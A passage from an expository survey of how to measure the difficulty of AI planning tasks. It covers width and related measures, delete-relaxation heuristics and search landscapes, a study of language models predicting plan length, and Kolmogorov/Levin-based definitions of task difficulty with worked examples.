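With three switches, the binary counter described earlier starts at 000 and has to pass through every number up to 111. Let the score fall by 1 when *x*₁ is on, by 2 when *x*₂ is on and by 4 when *x*₃ is on.

| State | Smallest new set of facts | Novelty | Score |
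|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | (start) | | 0 |
| 001 | *x*₁ | 1 | −1 |
| 010 | *x*₂ | 1 | −2 |
| 011 | *x*₁, *x*₂ | 2 | −3 |
| 100 | *x*₃ | 1 | −4 |
| 101 | *x*₁, *x*₃ | 2 | −5 |
| 110 | *x*₂, *x*₃ | 2 | −6 |
| 111 | *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ | 3 | −7 |

Each correct action lowers the score by 1, and each weight concerns a single switch, so the correlation complexity is 1. The width is 3, because no set of one or two facts first becomes true at the seventh step. With *n* switches, the correlation complexity is still 1 and the width is *n*.

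IW(1) fails on this task because it discards 011. IW(2) keeps every state up to 110. The last state, which is the goal, has novelty 3, so whether IW(2) succeeds depends on when the program checks for the goal. Lipovetzky and Geffner's original version discards a state as soon as its novelty is too high, so it would discard the goal state. Dold and Helmert's version checks for the goal first, so IW(2) returns the plan. Dold and Helmert give the effective width as the number of bits, but by their own algorithm it is 2 here, one less than the width.

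The two measures differ on the counter because only width limits plan length. A plan that IW(*k*) finds can't have more steps than there are sets of at most *k* facts, so a task whose shortest plan is exponentially long must have a large width. A counter with 30 switches takes more than a billion steps, but its correlation complexity shows only that each step is easy to choose.

### A shortcut

The opposite happens when a hard task gains a shortcut. Any solvable task can be given a new start state with two actions, one leading to the old start state and the other directly to a new goal state. The agent can also reach the new goal from the old goal.

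The width falls to 1, since one action now solves the task. The correlation complexity does not change, because the agent can still enter the old task and solve it the long way, so the score has to work in all the old states too.

An evaluator might reasonably prefer either measure. Width is appropriate if the agent will search from the start and take the shortest route it finds. Correlation complexity is more relevant if the agent might make a mistake and have to continue from the resulting state, but a single difficult state can raise it, even one that no sensible agent would enter.

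### The river measure

Dold and Helmert propose the river measure as a compromise. They compare the score to the height of a landscape and imagine pouring water onto the start state. The water flows to any neighbouring state with a lower score, then onwards from there. Only the start state and the states the water reaches before the goal have to satisfy the two conditions for correlation complexity. The river measure is the smallest dimension of a score that meets this requirement.

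In the shortcut example, the score can be chosen so that only the new goal fact lowers it. A search that moves only to lower-scoring states then never enters the old task, so the river measure is 1.

For solvable tasks, Dold and Helmert prove these relations:

- river measure ≤ correlation complexity
- river measure ≤ optimistic width + 1 ≤ effective width + 1 ≤ width + 1

The first holds because a score that works from every state also works from the states the water reaches. The second comes from turning a plan found by IW(*k*) into a score. Each state on the plan was the first to make some set of *k* facts true, and the score gives that set a negative weight large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones. If another action leads to a different state in which the same *k* facts are true, the score also needs a positive weight on those *k* facts together with one more that distinguishes the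 wrong state from the right one, so the bound is *k* + 1.

Adding facts to a task can make these measures smaller. Dold and Helmert show that if every action also advances a step counter, the optimistic width of any task that needs at least one action becomes 1 and the river measure becomes at most 2, however hard the original task was. "This is step 17" is a new fact the first time the search reaches step 17, so with a lucky order of actions, IW(1) keeps exactly the right states. The task is no easier, and IW(1) only appears to do well because its pruning now depends entirely on a lucky order.

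Removing facts can have the opposite effect. In one VisitAll task, an agent starts in the middle of a 3-by-3 grid and has to visit the four corners. If the task records every visited square, an agent following a score that rewards each visited square goes around the edge, and the river measure is 1. Many planners delete the records for the other squares, since they aren't part of the goal. This raises the river measure to 2, because an agent following a score that values each fact separately can get stuck on whichever side square scores best. The task and its shortest plans stay the same, so comparing these measures across domains carries some of the same risk as comparing plan lengths.

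### Tasks with numbers

Width originally applied only to tasks described by true-or-false facts. *A Notion of Width for Numeric Planning Problems* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) extended it to tasks with quantities such as position or fuel. In this version, a state counts as new if it is the first to satisfy a condition from the goal or an action's preconditions, or if it comes closer to satisfying one than any earlier state did.

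In the sailing example, a boat has to reach an area bounded by diagonal lines. It starts 10 units short on each of two conditions. Sailing west reduces the first shortfall to 7 but increases the second to 13, while sailing north-west reduces the first to 7 and leaves the second at 10. Tracking each condition separately doesn't show that north-west is better, but also tracking the sum of the two shortfalls does, so the width is 2.

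The running time now also depends on how many times the agent can get closer to a condition, which may be unlimited in some tasks. Rosa and colleagues tested 10,248 single-goal tasks from 20 competition domains. Averaged over the domains, about 50% of tasks had an effective width of 1 or 2, 39% had a higher width, and in the rest the goal already held at the start. Single goals were therefore less consistently easy than in Lipovetzky and Geffner's experiment. In the sailing tasks where the boat could also accelerate, all 50 had an effective width above 2. Rosa and colleagues suggest that the search favours faster and faster movement towards the target, so the boat overshoots.

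### How hard it is to compute width

To decide whether a task has width at most *k*, a program has to reason about every shortest plan for every set of facts in the sequence. Song and colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete when *k* is part of the input. For hardness, they use the fact that an unsolvable task has infinite width, while a solvable task with *N* facts has width at most *N*. Asking whether the width is at most *N* is therefore the same as asking whether the task has a plan. For membership in PSPACE, they give an algorithm. Nguyen found that it can miss some of the sequences their definition allows, but adds that this doesn't in itself affect the theorem.

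If *k* is fixed in advance, for example at 2, deciding whether a task has width at most *k* is coNP-complete. Running IW(*k*) without a goal and listing all the sets of facts it finds then takes polynomial time. To show that the width is greater than *k*, one can give plans that rule out possible sequences of these sets. A plan might make a set true sooner than IW(*k*) did, or make it true at the right time but in a state where no action leads to the next set. If the sets and links that remain don't connect the start to the goal, the width is greater than *k*.

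Nguyen proved that even a rough estimate of width can be just as hard to compute, including for a task that someone has already solved. The proof constructs tasks whose width is either 1 or proportional to the number of facts, and telling these cases apart is NP-hard even for a program that has been given the only shortest plan. These tasks look very simple, with at most two actions available in any state and no dead ends, and a wrong choice adds only one action.

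Unless P = NP, a polynomial-time estimate that is never too low must therefore sometimes be too high by a factor proportional to *N*. A program that always answers *N* does about as well. If the estimate can also be too low, always answering √*N* is about as good as any method.

### Competing states

Nguyen's proof starts with how a set of facts can fail when a task has only one shortest plan. Each state on that plan has competitors, which are all the other states the agent could reach in the same number of actions or fewer. The set fails if it doesn't contain, for every competitor, at least one fact that is true in the plan's state and false in the competitor. The width is the size of the smallest set that doesn't fail, measured at the step that needs the most facts.

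In the three-block task, the right state after five actions has A and B on the table and C in the hand. One competing state, a step earlier, has all three blocks on the table. It differs only in that the hand doesn't hold C, so the set must include "the hand holds C". Another competing state has B on A and C in the hand, so the set also needs either "A is clear" or "B is on the table". The smallest set that works therefore has two facts.

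The tasks in Nguyen's proof each contain a logical formula. The agent chooses between a safe route and a testing route, which take equally long to reach a checkpoint. On the safe route, it keeps a collection of facts called tags. On the testing route, it chooses values for the formula's variables and picks one tag. If the values satisfy the formula, it loses that tag. With two tags, these states are possible at the checkpoint:

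| Route | Facts at the checkpoint | Fact of the safe state that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| safe | tag 1, tag 2, marker | |
| testing, formula satisfied, tag 1 picked | tag 2, marker, note that tag 1 is missing | tag 1 |
| testing, formula satisfied, tag 2 picked | tag 1, marker, note that tag 2 is missing | tag 2 |
| testing, formula not satisfied | tag 1, tag 2, a different marker | marker |

If no values satisfy the formula, the middle two rows can't occur, and the marker alone identifies the safe state. If some values do satisfy it, each tag rules out a competitor that nothing else rules out, so the set needs both tags and the marker. With 1,024 tags, the width is 1 if the formula can't be satisfied and 1,025 if it can, so determining the width means deciding whether the formula can be satisfied. After the checkpoint, an agent that took the testing route needs one extra action for repairs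 before it reaches the goal, so the safe route is always the only shortest plan.

Knowing the plan doesn't help because the width depends on states that are not on it, and a short task description can produce exponentially many of them. When the input lists every reachable state, a simple method works much better. It repeatedly picks the fact that rules out the most remaining competitors, and Nguyen shows that a method of this kind comes within a logarithmic factor of the width. But breadth-first search can directly solve any task small enough for a program to list all its states.

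## Estimating difficulty without solving the task

Because width is hard to compute, planners rely on rougher estimates that take only polynomial time. Most of these come from the delete relaxation, a simplified version of the task in which actions never make a fact false. In relaxed Blocksworld, the hand still counts as empty after it picks up a block, and a block still counts as clear after another is placed on it.

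If all preconditions are positive, any plan for the real task also works in the relaxed one, so the length of a shortest relaxed plan, written *h*⁺, never exceeds the true distance to the goal. Bylander's results show that finding a relaxed plan is easy but finding a shortest one is NP-hard, so planners approximate *h*⁺.

### The additive heuristic

Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, give each fact its own estimated cost:

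- If the fact is already true, its cost is 0.
- Otherwise, its cost is 1 plus the total cost of the preconditions of an action that makes it true, using whichever action gives the lowest result.

The additive heuristic is the sum of the costs of the goal facts. To compute it, a program gives every true fact a cost of 0 and every other fact a cost of infinity, then lowers the costs until they stop changing. If a goal fact still has infinite cost at the end, the task is unsolvable. But a finite result doesn't guarantee that a plan exists, because the relaxed task can be solvable when the real one is not.

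Adding the estimates for the individual facts assumes that the agent achieves each fact separately. If one action helps with several facts, the heuristic counts it several times and can overestimate the distance. Taking the largest estimate gives the max heuristic, which never overestimates but reflects only the hardest fact. Bonet and Geffner used the additive version in their planner HSP, which solved 82 of the 140 tasks in the first round of a 1998 competition, while none of the other three planners solved more than 64.

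### The three-block task by hand

In the three-block task, A starts on B and B on C, and the goal is to have C on A. These are the costs that matter at the start:

| Fact | Cheapest action that makes it true | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| B is clear | unstack A from B | 1 |
| C is clear | unstack B from C, which needs B clear | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| the hand holds C | pick up C, which needs C clear | 1 + 2 = 3 |
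| C is on A | stack C on A, which needs the hand to hold C | 1 + 3 = 4 |

The estimate is four actions, but the shortest plan has six. The estimate leaves out putting down A and putting down B, which the relaxation makes unnecessary because the hand always counts as empty.

The error changes as the agent follows the plan:

| Latest action | True distance | *h*⁺ | Additive heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
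| (start) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| unstack A from B | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| put A down | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| unstack B from C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| put B down | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| pick up C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| stack C on A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the first action, the additive heuristic is too high because it counts putting A down three times, once because the last action requires A to be clear and twice because two other actions require a free hand. The first action therefore looks like a mistake, even though it is the only one available.

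Later, an agent that follows the heuristic makes the right choice, because putting B on the table leads to a state with an estimate of 2, while mistakenly stacking B on A leads to one with an estimate of 3.

On the binary counter described earlier, counting an action each time it is needed gives the exact answer. Each switch needs all the switches to its right to be on, so the action counts from right to left are 1, 2, 4 and so on, which add up to 2^*n* − 1 for *n* switches. By contrast, *h*⁺ is only *n*, because in the relaxed task each switch stays on once the agent has turned it on.

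### Local minima and dead ends

An inaccurate estimate can still guide a search well if it usually falls as the agent gets closer to the goal. Hoffmann's *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (2011) treats the estimate as the height of a landscape and studies where a search can get stuck. In a local minimum, the agent must pass through states with higher estimates before it can reach a lower one, while on a bench it can get there through states with the same estimate. The start of the three-block task is a local minimum under the additive heuristic and a bench under *h*⁺.

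The exit distance of a state is the number of steps from it to the nearest state that has the same estimate and a neighbour with a lower one. Hoffmann's planner FF uses enforced hill-climbing, which runs a breadth-first search until it finds a state with a lower estimate, moves there and starts again. If the exit distance never exceeds some fixed number, each search is short and the method takes polynomial time.

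Hoffmann classified 30 domains and variants by their landscapes under *h*⁺:

| Landscape | Number of domains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Some dead ends have a finite estimate | 6 | Airport, FreeCell, Mystery |
| No such dead ends, but exit distances from local minima have no fixed limit | 7 | Blocksworld with a hand, PSR, Rovers |
| Only exit distances from benches have no fixed limit | 5 | Towers of Hanoi, Grid, Blocksworld without a hand |
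| Fixed limits on both | 12 | Gripper, Logistics, Satellite |

FF performed very well in 11 of the 12 domains in the last row. In Logistics, enforced hill-climbing with *h*⁺ never has to search more than two steps ahead, no matter how many packages there are.

Hoffmann's proofs show why some domains have no local minima. Suppose the first action of every shortest real plan also belongs to some shortest relaxed plan, and the agent can always undo that action. After taking the action, the agent can replace it in the relaxed plan with the action that undoes it. This restores every fact the first action made false, so the rest of the relaxed plan still works. The new relaxed plan is no longer than the old one, so the estimate never rises along a shortest real plan.

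Local minima appear when the relaxed task has shortcuts that don't exist in the real one. In one of Hoffmann's examples, B is on A, the hand holds C, and the goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The agent has to put C down, move B to the table and then stack C on B. In the relaxed task, it can stack C on B immediately, because B stays clear and can still be moved. Putting C down raises *h*⁺ from 3 to 4, so this correct first step looks worse than stacking C on B immediately.

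Dead ends with a finite estimate are more dangerous because the agent can't recover from them. In Mystery, trucks have limited fuel, but a relaxed plan can keep reusing the same fuel. In Airport, relaxed plans let two aircraft drive through each other.

This classification differs from the complexity classes described earlier. PSR is easy for a program written for it, but its local minima can be arbitrarily hard to escape, which helps explain why general planners performed poorly on it. The landscape also depends on how the task is written. Blocksworld has no local minima under *h*⁺ if a block moves in a single action, but adding a hand creates local minima with no fixed limit on the exit distance.

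These proofs use *h*⁺, which planners can't compute quickly. FF instead uses the length of a relaxed plan that may not be the shortest, and this estimate provably detects the same dead ends. Hoffmann also sampled states from random tasks in 13 domains that have no local minima under *h*⁺. In all of them except Grid and the Towers of Hanoi, there was almost always a path to the goal along which FF's estimate never increased.

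### Random tasks and phase transitions

Hoffmann's limits hold for the worst state in each domain. Other researchers generate tasks at random and measure how hard they usually are. Suppose a program fixes the number of facts and then creates actions at random. With few actions, hardly any task has a plan, and a search soon runs out of states. As the number of actions grows, the proportion of solvable tasks rises quickly over a range called the phase transition, and beyond it almost every task has plenty of plans. Search tends to take longest in the phase transition, because the agent can reach many states but few routes, if any, lead to the goal.

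Bylander studied random STRIPS tasks with simplified planning algorithms and found that naive hill-climbing solves most of the solvable ones. These algorithms were too simple for the hard tasks near the phase transition. Rintanen (2004) investigated those tasks in *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*, and also criticised the standard benchmarks as unrepresentative because simple domain-specific programs can solve almost all of them in polynomial time. The benchmarks' designers had made them harder by adding packages and aeroplanes, until some had thousands of facts.

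In *Problem Difficulty and the Phase Transition in Heuristic Search*, Cohen and Beck (2017) studied greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. In an abstract model of search problems, the hardest tasks for this method were near the phase transition. The same was true of several familiar problems, including grid navigation and the Towers of Hanoi, though the sliding-tile puzzle deviated from this pattern. In a second 2017 paper, *Cost-Based Heuristics and Node Re-Expansions across the Phase Transition*, they found that large differences between action costs also increase search effort, almost exclusively near the transition. They suggest local minima may be the reason.

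A phase transition describes a task generator, so it can't give the difficulty of a particular task. Two tasks produced by the same generator with the same settings can take very different amounts of search.

### Heavy tails

Run times on a single task can vary widely if the search makes random choices, for example to break ties. If the distribution of run times is heavy-tailed, very long runs are much more common than they would be with exponential decay. Suppose that 10% of runs take more than 1,000 steps. If the chance of exceeding a given number of steps falls exponentially with that number, only one run in ten billion takes more than 10,000 steps. If the chance is inversely proportional to that number, one run in a hundred does.

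Cohen and Beck, in *Fat- and Heavy-Tailed Behavior in Satisficing Planning*, found heavy tails in six competition domains, both across random tasks and across repeated runs on one task. The tails tended to appear in loosely constrained tasks, even though these take little effort on average. Such tasks have many plans, but an unlucky early choice can still keep a search in the wrong part of the state graph for a very long time.

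Restarting can avoid these long runs. In the example, the probability that three separate runs of 1,000 steps all fail is 0.1%, while a single run needs 100,000 steps to reduce the risk that far. Cohen (2021) found that greedy best-first search performed better with random restarts than without them, in *Empirical Models of Heuristic Search in AI Planning and Neural Sequence Decoding*.

*Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (2022) describes Sokoban tasks on which a search guided by neural networks usually takes a long time but occasionally finishes very quickly. This pattern was more common in the harder set of tasks. An evaluator who runs such a search only once could therefore overestimate or underestimate a task's difficulty.

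### Predicting plan length in seven domains

Debnath and colleagues tested how well quick estimates predict the length of a shortest plan. They generated 200 tasks in each of seven domains and ran breadth-first search on every task, with a limit of 12 actions and 5,000 states. This gave them the shortest plan length for 1,061 of the 1,400 tasks, and they excluded the rest.

They trained models on the Depot, Rovers and Satellite domains, used Gripper to decide when to stop training, and tested on Blocksworld, Logistics and Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with meaningless names. They scored each estimate by its rank correlation with the true plan length. This correlation is 1 if both put the tasks in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.

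| Estimate | Blocksworld | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive heuristic | 0.894 | 0.976 | 0.923 | 0.931 |
| Language model's score | 0.845 | 0.909 | 0.723 | 0.826 |
| Number of unmet goal facts | 0.764 | 0.969 | 0.673 | 0.802 |
| Linear model of 28 structural features | 0.644 | 0.889 | 0.587 | 0.707 |
| Number of objects | 0.764 | 0.544 | 0.662 | 0.657 |
| Trained retrieval model | 0.294 | 0.652 | 0.254 | 0.400 |

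Debnath and colleagues developed the retrieval model, ARC, which compares a new task with 60 solved tasks from another domain and combines information from the most similar ones. It did worse than a linear model that used only part of the same information, and its results varied widely between training runs. For the language model's score, they showed 20 solved tasks from other domains to Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, and asked it to rate each new task from 0 to 100. They tested this on a smaller sample of 60 tasks per domain.

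Unlike Bonet and Geffner's, their additive heuristic builds up the relaxed task in levels, applying every available action at once, and adds up the levels at which the goal facts first appear. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2024) uses "additive heuristic" in the same sense. The two versions can give very different values. For a counter with 30 switches, Bonet and Geffner's gives the correct length of more than a billion actions, while the sum of levels is 465.

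The average of 0.931 is impressive for a method that needs no training, but it comes from short plans. Half of the labelled tasks in each test domain need at most five actions. In Logistics, every unmet goal appears at the same level, so the heuristic only counts them. Debnath and colleagues also calculated the correlations separately for each domain, so the results don't show that a score of 10 means the same thing in Blocksworld as in Logistics.

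### Changing the names but not the task

A good estimate of plan length may poorly predict whether an agent will succeed. In Logistics, the additive heuristic ordered the tasks almost perfectly, but the four language models that Debnath and colleagues tested solved none of the 40 tasks they tried.

In the renaming experiment mentioned earlier, Qwen 2.5-72B attempted the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, each time with a larger share of the predicate and action names replaced by meaningless ones. A program checked every plan by carrying it out.

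| Names replaced | Tasks with a valid plan |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27 of 40 (67.5%) |
| 25% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| 50% | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| 75% | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| 100% | 16 of 40 (40.0%) |

The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 40 tasks. In a separate test, the same model solved 30% of ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks. Those two groups contained different tasks, so this doesn't contradict the first result, but it shows how much success rates can depend on which tasks the evaluator picks.

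Debnath and colleagues also used difficulty scores to decide whether to give each task to Qwen or to a conventional planner. After they tuned the cut-off on 140 of Qwen's results, assigning tasks by the retrieval model's scores produced valid plans for 99% or 100% of tasks in each domain. They take this as evidence that a poor ranker can still be good at choosing which tasks to give a language model. But the planner solved every task in this test, so giving it all of them would also have scored 100%. Qwen failed almost every Logistics task, which suggests that the 99% there came mostly from giving almost every task to the planner. They did not try the additive heuristic in this experiment.

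### Why plan length is an imperfect measure

Debnath and colleagues define structural difficulty as the length of a shortest plan, but a long plan can be easy to find, as in the binary counter example. This also happens in ordinary domains such as Gripper, where carrying 100 balls between two rooms takes 299 actions if the robot can hold two at a time. Enforced hill-climbing with *h*⁺ never has to search more than two steps ahead in this task.

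A short plan can also be hard to find, as in the set cover problem described earlier. Suppose an agent has ten tokens and can choose from 100 actions, each of which uses up one token and achieves some of the goals. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten of the actions. The delete relaxation doesn't help decide whether ten tokens are enough, because the agent never runs out of tokens in the relaxed task.

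The limits on the breadth-first search exclude both kinds of task. The Gripper task exceeds the 12-action limit, and the token task would usually exceed the 5,000-state limit. The experiment therefore leaves out the tasks where plan length is most likely to be misleading.

Plan length and search effort differ even among the short tasks. Debnath and colleagues ran a second planner on 60 labelled tasks from each of the two Blocksworld domains and counted the states it explored. This count correlated with the number of objects at 0.916 in Blocksworld and 0.790 in Mystery Blocksworld. Plan length correlated less strongly with the number of objects, at 0.764 and 0.662, in the full sets of labelled tasks.

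Plan length also does not reflect the consequences of mistakes. A Blocksworld task and a Sokoban task might both have shortest plans of ten actions, but only the Sokoban task can become unsolvable after one wrong move.

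## Difficulty as the cost of finding a good policy

Width and planning heuristics start from a complete description of the task. Agents often don't have one, and must find a way of acting that works. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to evaluate AI systems, argues in a series of papers that a task's difficulty is the effort needed to find it.

### Environments, action sequences and policies

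The argument relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin flips have a complexity of about a million bits because a program that prints them can do little better than store them.

Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, considers an agent that sees a stream of random bits and earns a reward whenever it repeats the latest one. The correct sequence of actions is as complex as the stream, but the trivial policy "copy what you see" produces it. An evaluator who measured difficulty by the complexity of the actions would rate this easy task as extremely hard.

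Measuring the environment can also be misleading, because a complicated environment may have a simple solution. Hernández-Orallo proves that the shortest optimal policy is never much longer than a description of the environment and the length of an episode, so a simple environment always has a short optimal policy. A program containing that description can simulate every policy and choose the best, but it may be far too slow to use. The rules of chess are short, yet simulating every possible game is infeasible, so a useful measure of difficulty has to include running time.

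### Levin's search

Levin's universal search is a systematic way to find a program when it is quick to check whether a program is correct. In phase *i*, it runs every program of length *L* ≤ *i* bits for up to 2^(*i* − *L*) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets up to 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Phase 11 doubles these limits and adds the 11-bit programs.

If no program is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−*L*) over all programs is at most 1, so phase *i* takes at most 2^*i* steps. A program of length *L* that needs *S* steps succeeds once *i* reaches *L* + log₂ *S*. The phases through that one take at most about 2 · 2^*L* · *S* steps in total.

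Levin's Kt complexity is the logarithm of this search cost, leaving out the constant factor:

Kt(*x*) = the minimum of *L*(*p*) + log₂ *S*(*p*) over all programs *p* that produce *x*

Adding one bit to the program raises Kt by 1, as does doubling its running time, because either change doubles the computation the search needs. If the best program has 20 bits and runs for 1,024 steps, Kt is 30.

*C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) describes a test that used Kt to grade the difficulty of letter series like those in IQ tests. The series a, d, g, j (answer: m) has difficulty 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (answer: d) has difficulty 14. In preliminary experiments, people's success rates correlated with these difficulty values.

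### The cheapest acceptable policy

In an interactive task, the environment is distinct from the policy, unlike in a letter series, where the pattern is both the problem and the solution. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) bases difficulty on the policy. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and a policy is acceptable if its average reward is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. The difficulty of a task is the minimum of *L*(π) + log₂ *S*(π) over all acceptable policies π, where *S*(π) is the average number of computational steps the policy takes, not counting time spent waiting.

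The tolerance can greatly affect a task's difficulty. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, an agent sees two panels of dots of various sizes and has to choose the one with fewer dots. A short program can do this fairly well without counting, by picking random points in each panel and choosing the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. It is right 57.5% of the time with one point per panel, 74.6% with 10, and 86.8% with 100. The task is therefore less difficult for an evaluator who accepts 70% accuracy than for one who requires 85%.

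A simpler version of the definition leaves out running time. Its advantage is that no agent can solve a task whose difficulty exceeds the length of the agent's own program, because an agent that did would itself be a shorter acceptable policy. But this version would make almost all planning tasks equally easy. Breadth-first search is a short program, and an agent that can read the task description could use it to solve any solvable STRIPS task, given enough time and memory.

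### A maze and a lock

Suppose an agent can get out of a maze in 1,000 moves by always following the right-hand wall. The agent also faces a lock that opens only if the agent enters a particular sequence of 20 zeros and ones, and the lock gives no feedback on wrong attempts. The agent's programming language has eight instructions, each 3 bits long. Wall-following needs five instructions, and entering a stored code needs two instructions plus the code.

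| Task | Policy | Program length | Steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | follow the right-hand wall | 15 bits | 5,000 | 15 + 12.3 = 27.3 |
| Lock | enter the stored code | 26 bits | 20 | 26 + 4.3 = 30.3 |
| Lock that keeps each correct digit | press 0 and 1 alternately | 9 bits | 60 | 9 + 5.9 = 14.9 |

The ordinary lock is harder than the maze, although its plan is 50 times shorter. Levin's search would need about 1.3 billion steps to find the policy for the lock and 164 million for the maze. Making the maze ten times as long would raise its difficulty by log₂ 10, or 3.3, and make it about as hard as the lock. Doubling the length of the lock's code would add 21 to the lock's difficulty, and a maze would need about 17 billion moves to be as hard as that lock.

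The lock in the last row has the same code but ignores wrong digits and keeps correct ones. Pressing 0 and 1 alternately opens it in at most 40 presses, whatever the code is. Feedback also shortens the search in tasks with several parts. Hernández-Orallo points out that an agent can search for each part of the solution separately if it can tell when each part is right. For two ordinary 20-digit locks, the agent then has about 2 million combinations to try, compared with more than a trillion if it learns only whether both codes are right.

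A planner with a full description of the lock could read the code and enter it at once. The lock is hard only for an agent that lacks this information. Plan length and width do not measure this difficulty because they assume a full description.

### What the number depends on

A different programming language can reverse the ranking of the maze and the lock. If the language had a single instruction that entered the right code, the lock's policy would take 3 bits. Program lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This constant matters little for very complex policies, but it can easily exceed the 3 bits that separate the maze from the lock. The choice of language is also an assumption about what the agent already knows, since an agent that has learned wall-following could treat it as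 one instruction.

Kolmogorov complexity is impossible to compute in general, because no program can always determine whether another will finish. Kt avoids this problem because it counts running time, so a search can abandon any program that has run for too long. In practice, though, the search quickly becomes too large. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, quotes a criticism that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the letter-series test meant running more than 2 trillion programs. Hernández-Orallo replies that test designers can use a lot of computation for this, because they do it once, before anyone takes the test. But interactive tasks can need long policies, and even a 200-bit policy, about 67 instructions in the maze language, is far too long to find by exhaustive search.

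When rewards vary by chance, an agent may have to try a policy many times to know whether it is acceptable, which adds to the task's difficulty. With average reward *r*, standard deviation σ and threshold *c*, Hernández-Orallo estimates the number of trials needed for 95% confidence as 1.96² σ² / (*r* − *c*)². Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time, so σ is 0.4. Confirming that its success rate is above a threshold of 60% takes about 16 trials, while a threshold of 75% requires about 246. Multiplying the running time by the number of trials adds 4 to the difficulty in the first case and 7.9 in the second.

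Like a complexity class, the definition needs a family of tasks. If the only question is 1252 ÷ 626, the policy "answer 2" is perfect and involves no division. To avoid this, Hernández-Orallo measures a single instance relative to its family. For each level of tolerance, the evaluator identifies the acceptable policy for the whole family that takes the least effort to find, then goes through these policies from the most lenient level to the strictest. The instance's difficulty is the effort needed to find the first of these policies that solves it.

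Researchers can compare families from different domains by mixing them. If a random mixture of two families is no harder than the first alone, then solving the first also solves the second. For example, a policy for general addition also solves the task of adding zero. Hernández-Orallo also suggests a distance between two families, which is twice the difficulty of an even mixture minus the sum of their separate difficulties. It is zero for identical families and large for hard families that have nothing in common. This distance compares domains by the knowledge they require, but calculating it requires solving the search problem three times, once for each family and once for the mixture.

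### Sampling policies instead of searching

Another way to estimate difficulty, which takes less computation, is to generate random policies and see how many do well. Test designers usually derive difficulty from the results of a population of people, which makes it extrinsic, while measures such as plan length are intrinsic to the task. Random policies provide a population without testing any real agents.

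Hernández-Orallo tried this in 2013 with a ring of 21 cells, each containing 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates all the cells at every step. The agent occupies one cell, can see the cells around it, and can move or change its own cell. It gets more reward when nearby cells contain 1. The policies were random programs of up to 20 instructions, written in a language with six instructions, and each ran for 300 steps. Hernández-Orallo estimated the complexity of each program by simplifying and compressing it.

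The most direct measure is the complexity of the simplest policy that earns the highest reward. Hernández-Orallo also calculated how many policies someone would have to draw, with simpler ones more likely, to have a 50% chance of finding one close enough to the best. The logarithm of this number is the sampled difficulty. A tolerance of 10% means a policy can fall short of the best reward by 10% of the gap between the average and the best. Each entry below gives the results for samples of 1,900 and then 9,500 policies.

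| Update rule | Complexity of simplest best policy | Sampled difficulty, no tolerance | 10% tolerance | 25% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 3, 5 | 4.9, 5.4 | 4.0, 4.1 | 3.6, 3.7 |
| 110 | 7, 15 | 8.9, 12.4 | 7.7, 10.0 | 3.1, 8.9 |
| 122 | 5, 5 | 8.0, 8.7 | 7.9, 8.5 | 7.4, 7.6 |
| 164 | 7, 7 | 8.8, 10.5 | 8.3, 9.4 | 8.3, 9.4 |

Hernández-Orallo concludes that the sampled difficulty is more robust than the complexity of the best policy, which more than doubled for rule 110. But the sampled difficulty is defined relative to the best known policy, so it can also change whenever someone finds a better one. With a larger sample, rule 110's sampled difficulty at 25% tolerance rose from 3.1 to 8.9, moving it from the easiest environment to the second hardest. The larger sample contained a better policy, which raised the best reward from 0.74 to 0.81. The threshold for an acceptable policy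 therefore rose from about 0.70 to 0.75, more than any policy in the smaller sample had earned.

The experiment supports the claim that complex environments need not be difficult. Earlier studies ranked the same four rules by the complexity of the patterns they produce. Rule 164 was the simplest, but with no tolerance it was the second hardest for the agent. Four environments are too few to estimate how often this happens.

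### Measures from reinforcement learning

Most agents improve policies that already work fairly well, and blind sampling does not account for this. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error using rewards, provides measures that are closer to how such agents learn. Most of these measures describe Markov decision processes. They estimate how much experience an agent needs, not how hard it is to compute a policy when the rules are known.

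Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, divide hardness into two parts. One is the difficulty of visiting all the states. The other is the difficulty of working out a good policy from what the agent has seen. They survey existing measures and find that none captures both:

- The diameter is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the best route, for whichever pair of states is furthest apart. It ignores rewards.
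- The environmental value norm measures how much luck in a single step can change the agent's prospects. It is the largest standard deviation, over all states and actions, of the value of the next state. It ignores the difficulty of reaching states.
- The suboptimality gap of an action is the expected reward an agent loses by taking it instead of the best action. Small gaps make the best action hard to identify, but if all the gaps are small, almost any policy is nearly optimal.

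The maze and the lock show how much these measures can miss. Nothing in either task is random, so the value norm is zero for both. The maze's diameter is at least the distance from its entrance to its exit. The lock's diameter is at most about 40, because an agent that knows the way can finish its current attempt and then reach any state in 20 presses. It doesn't reflect the million or so codes an agent might have to try before finding the right one.

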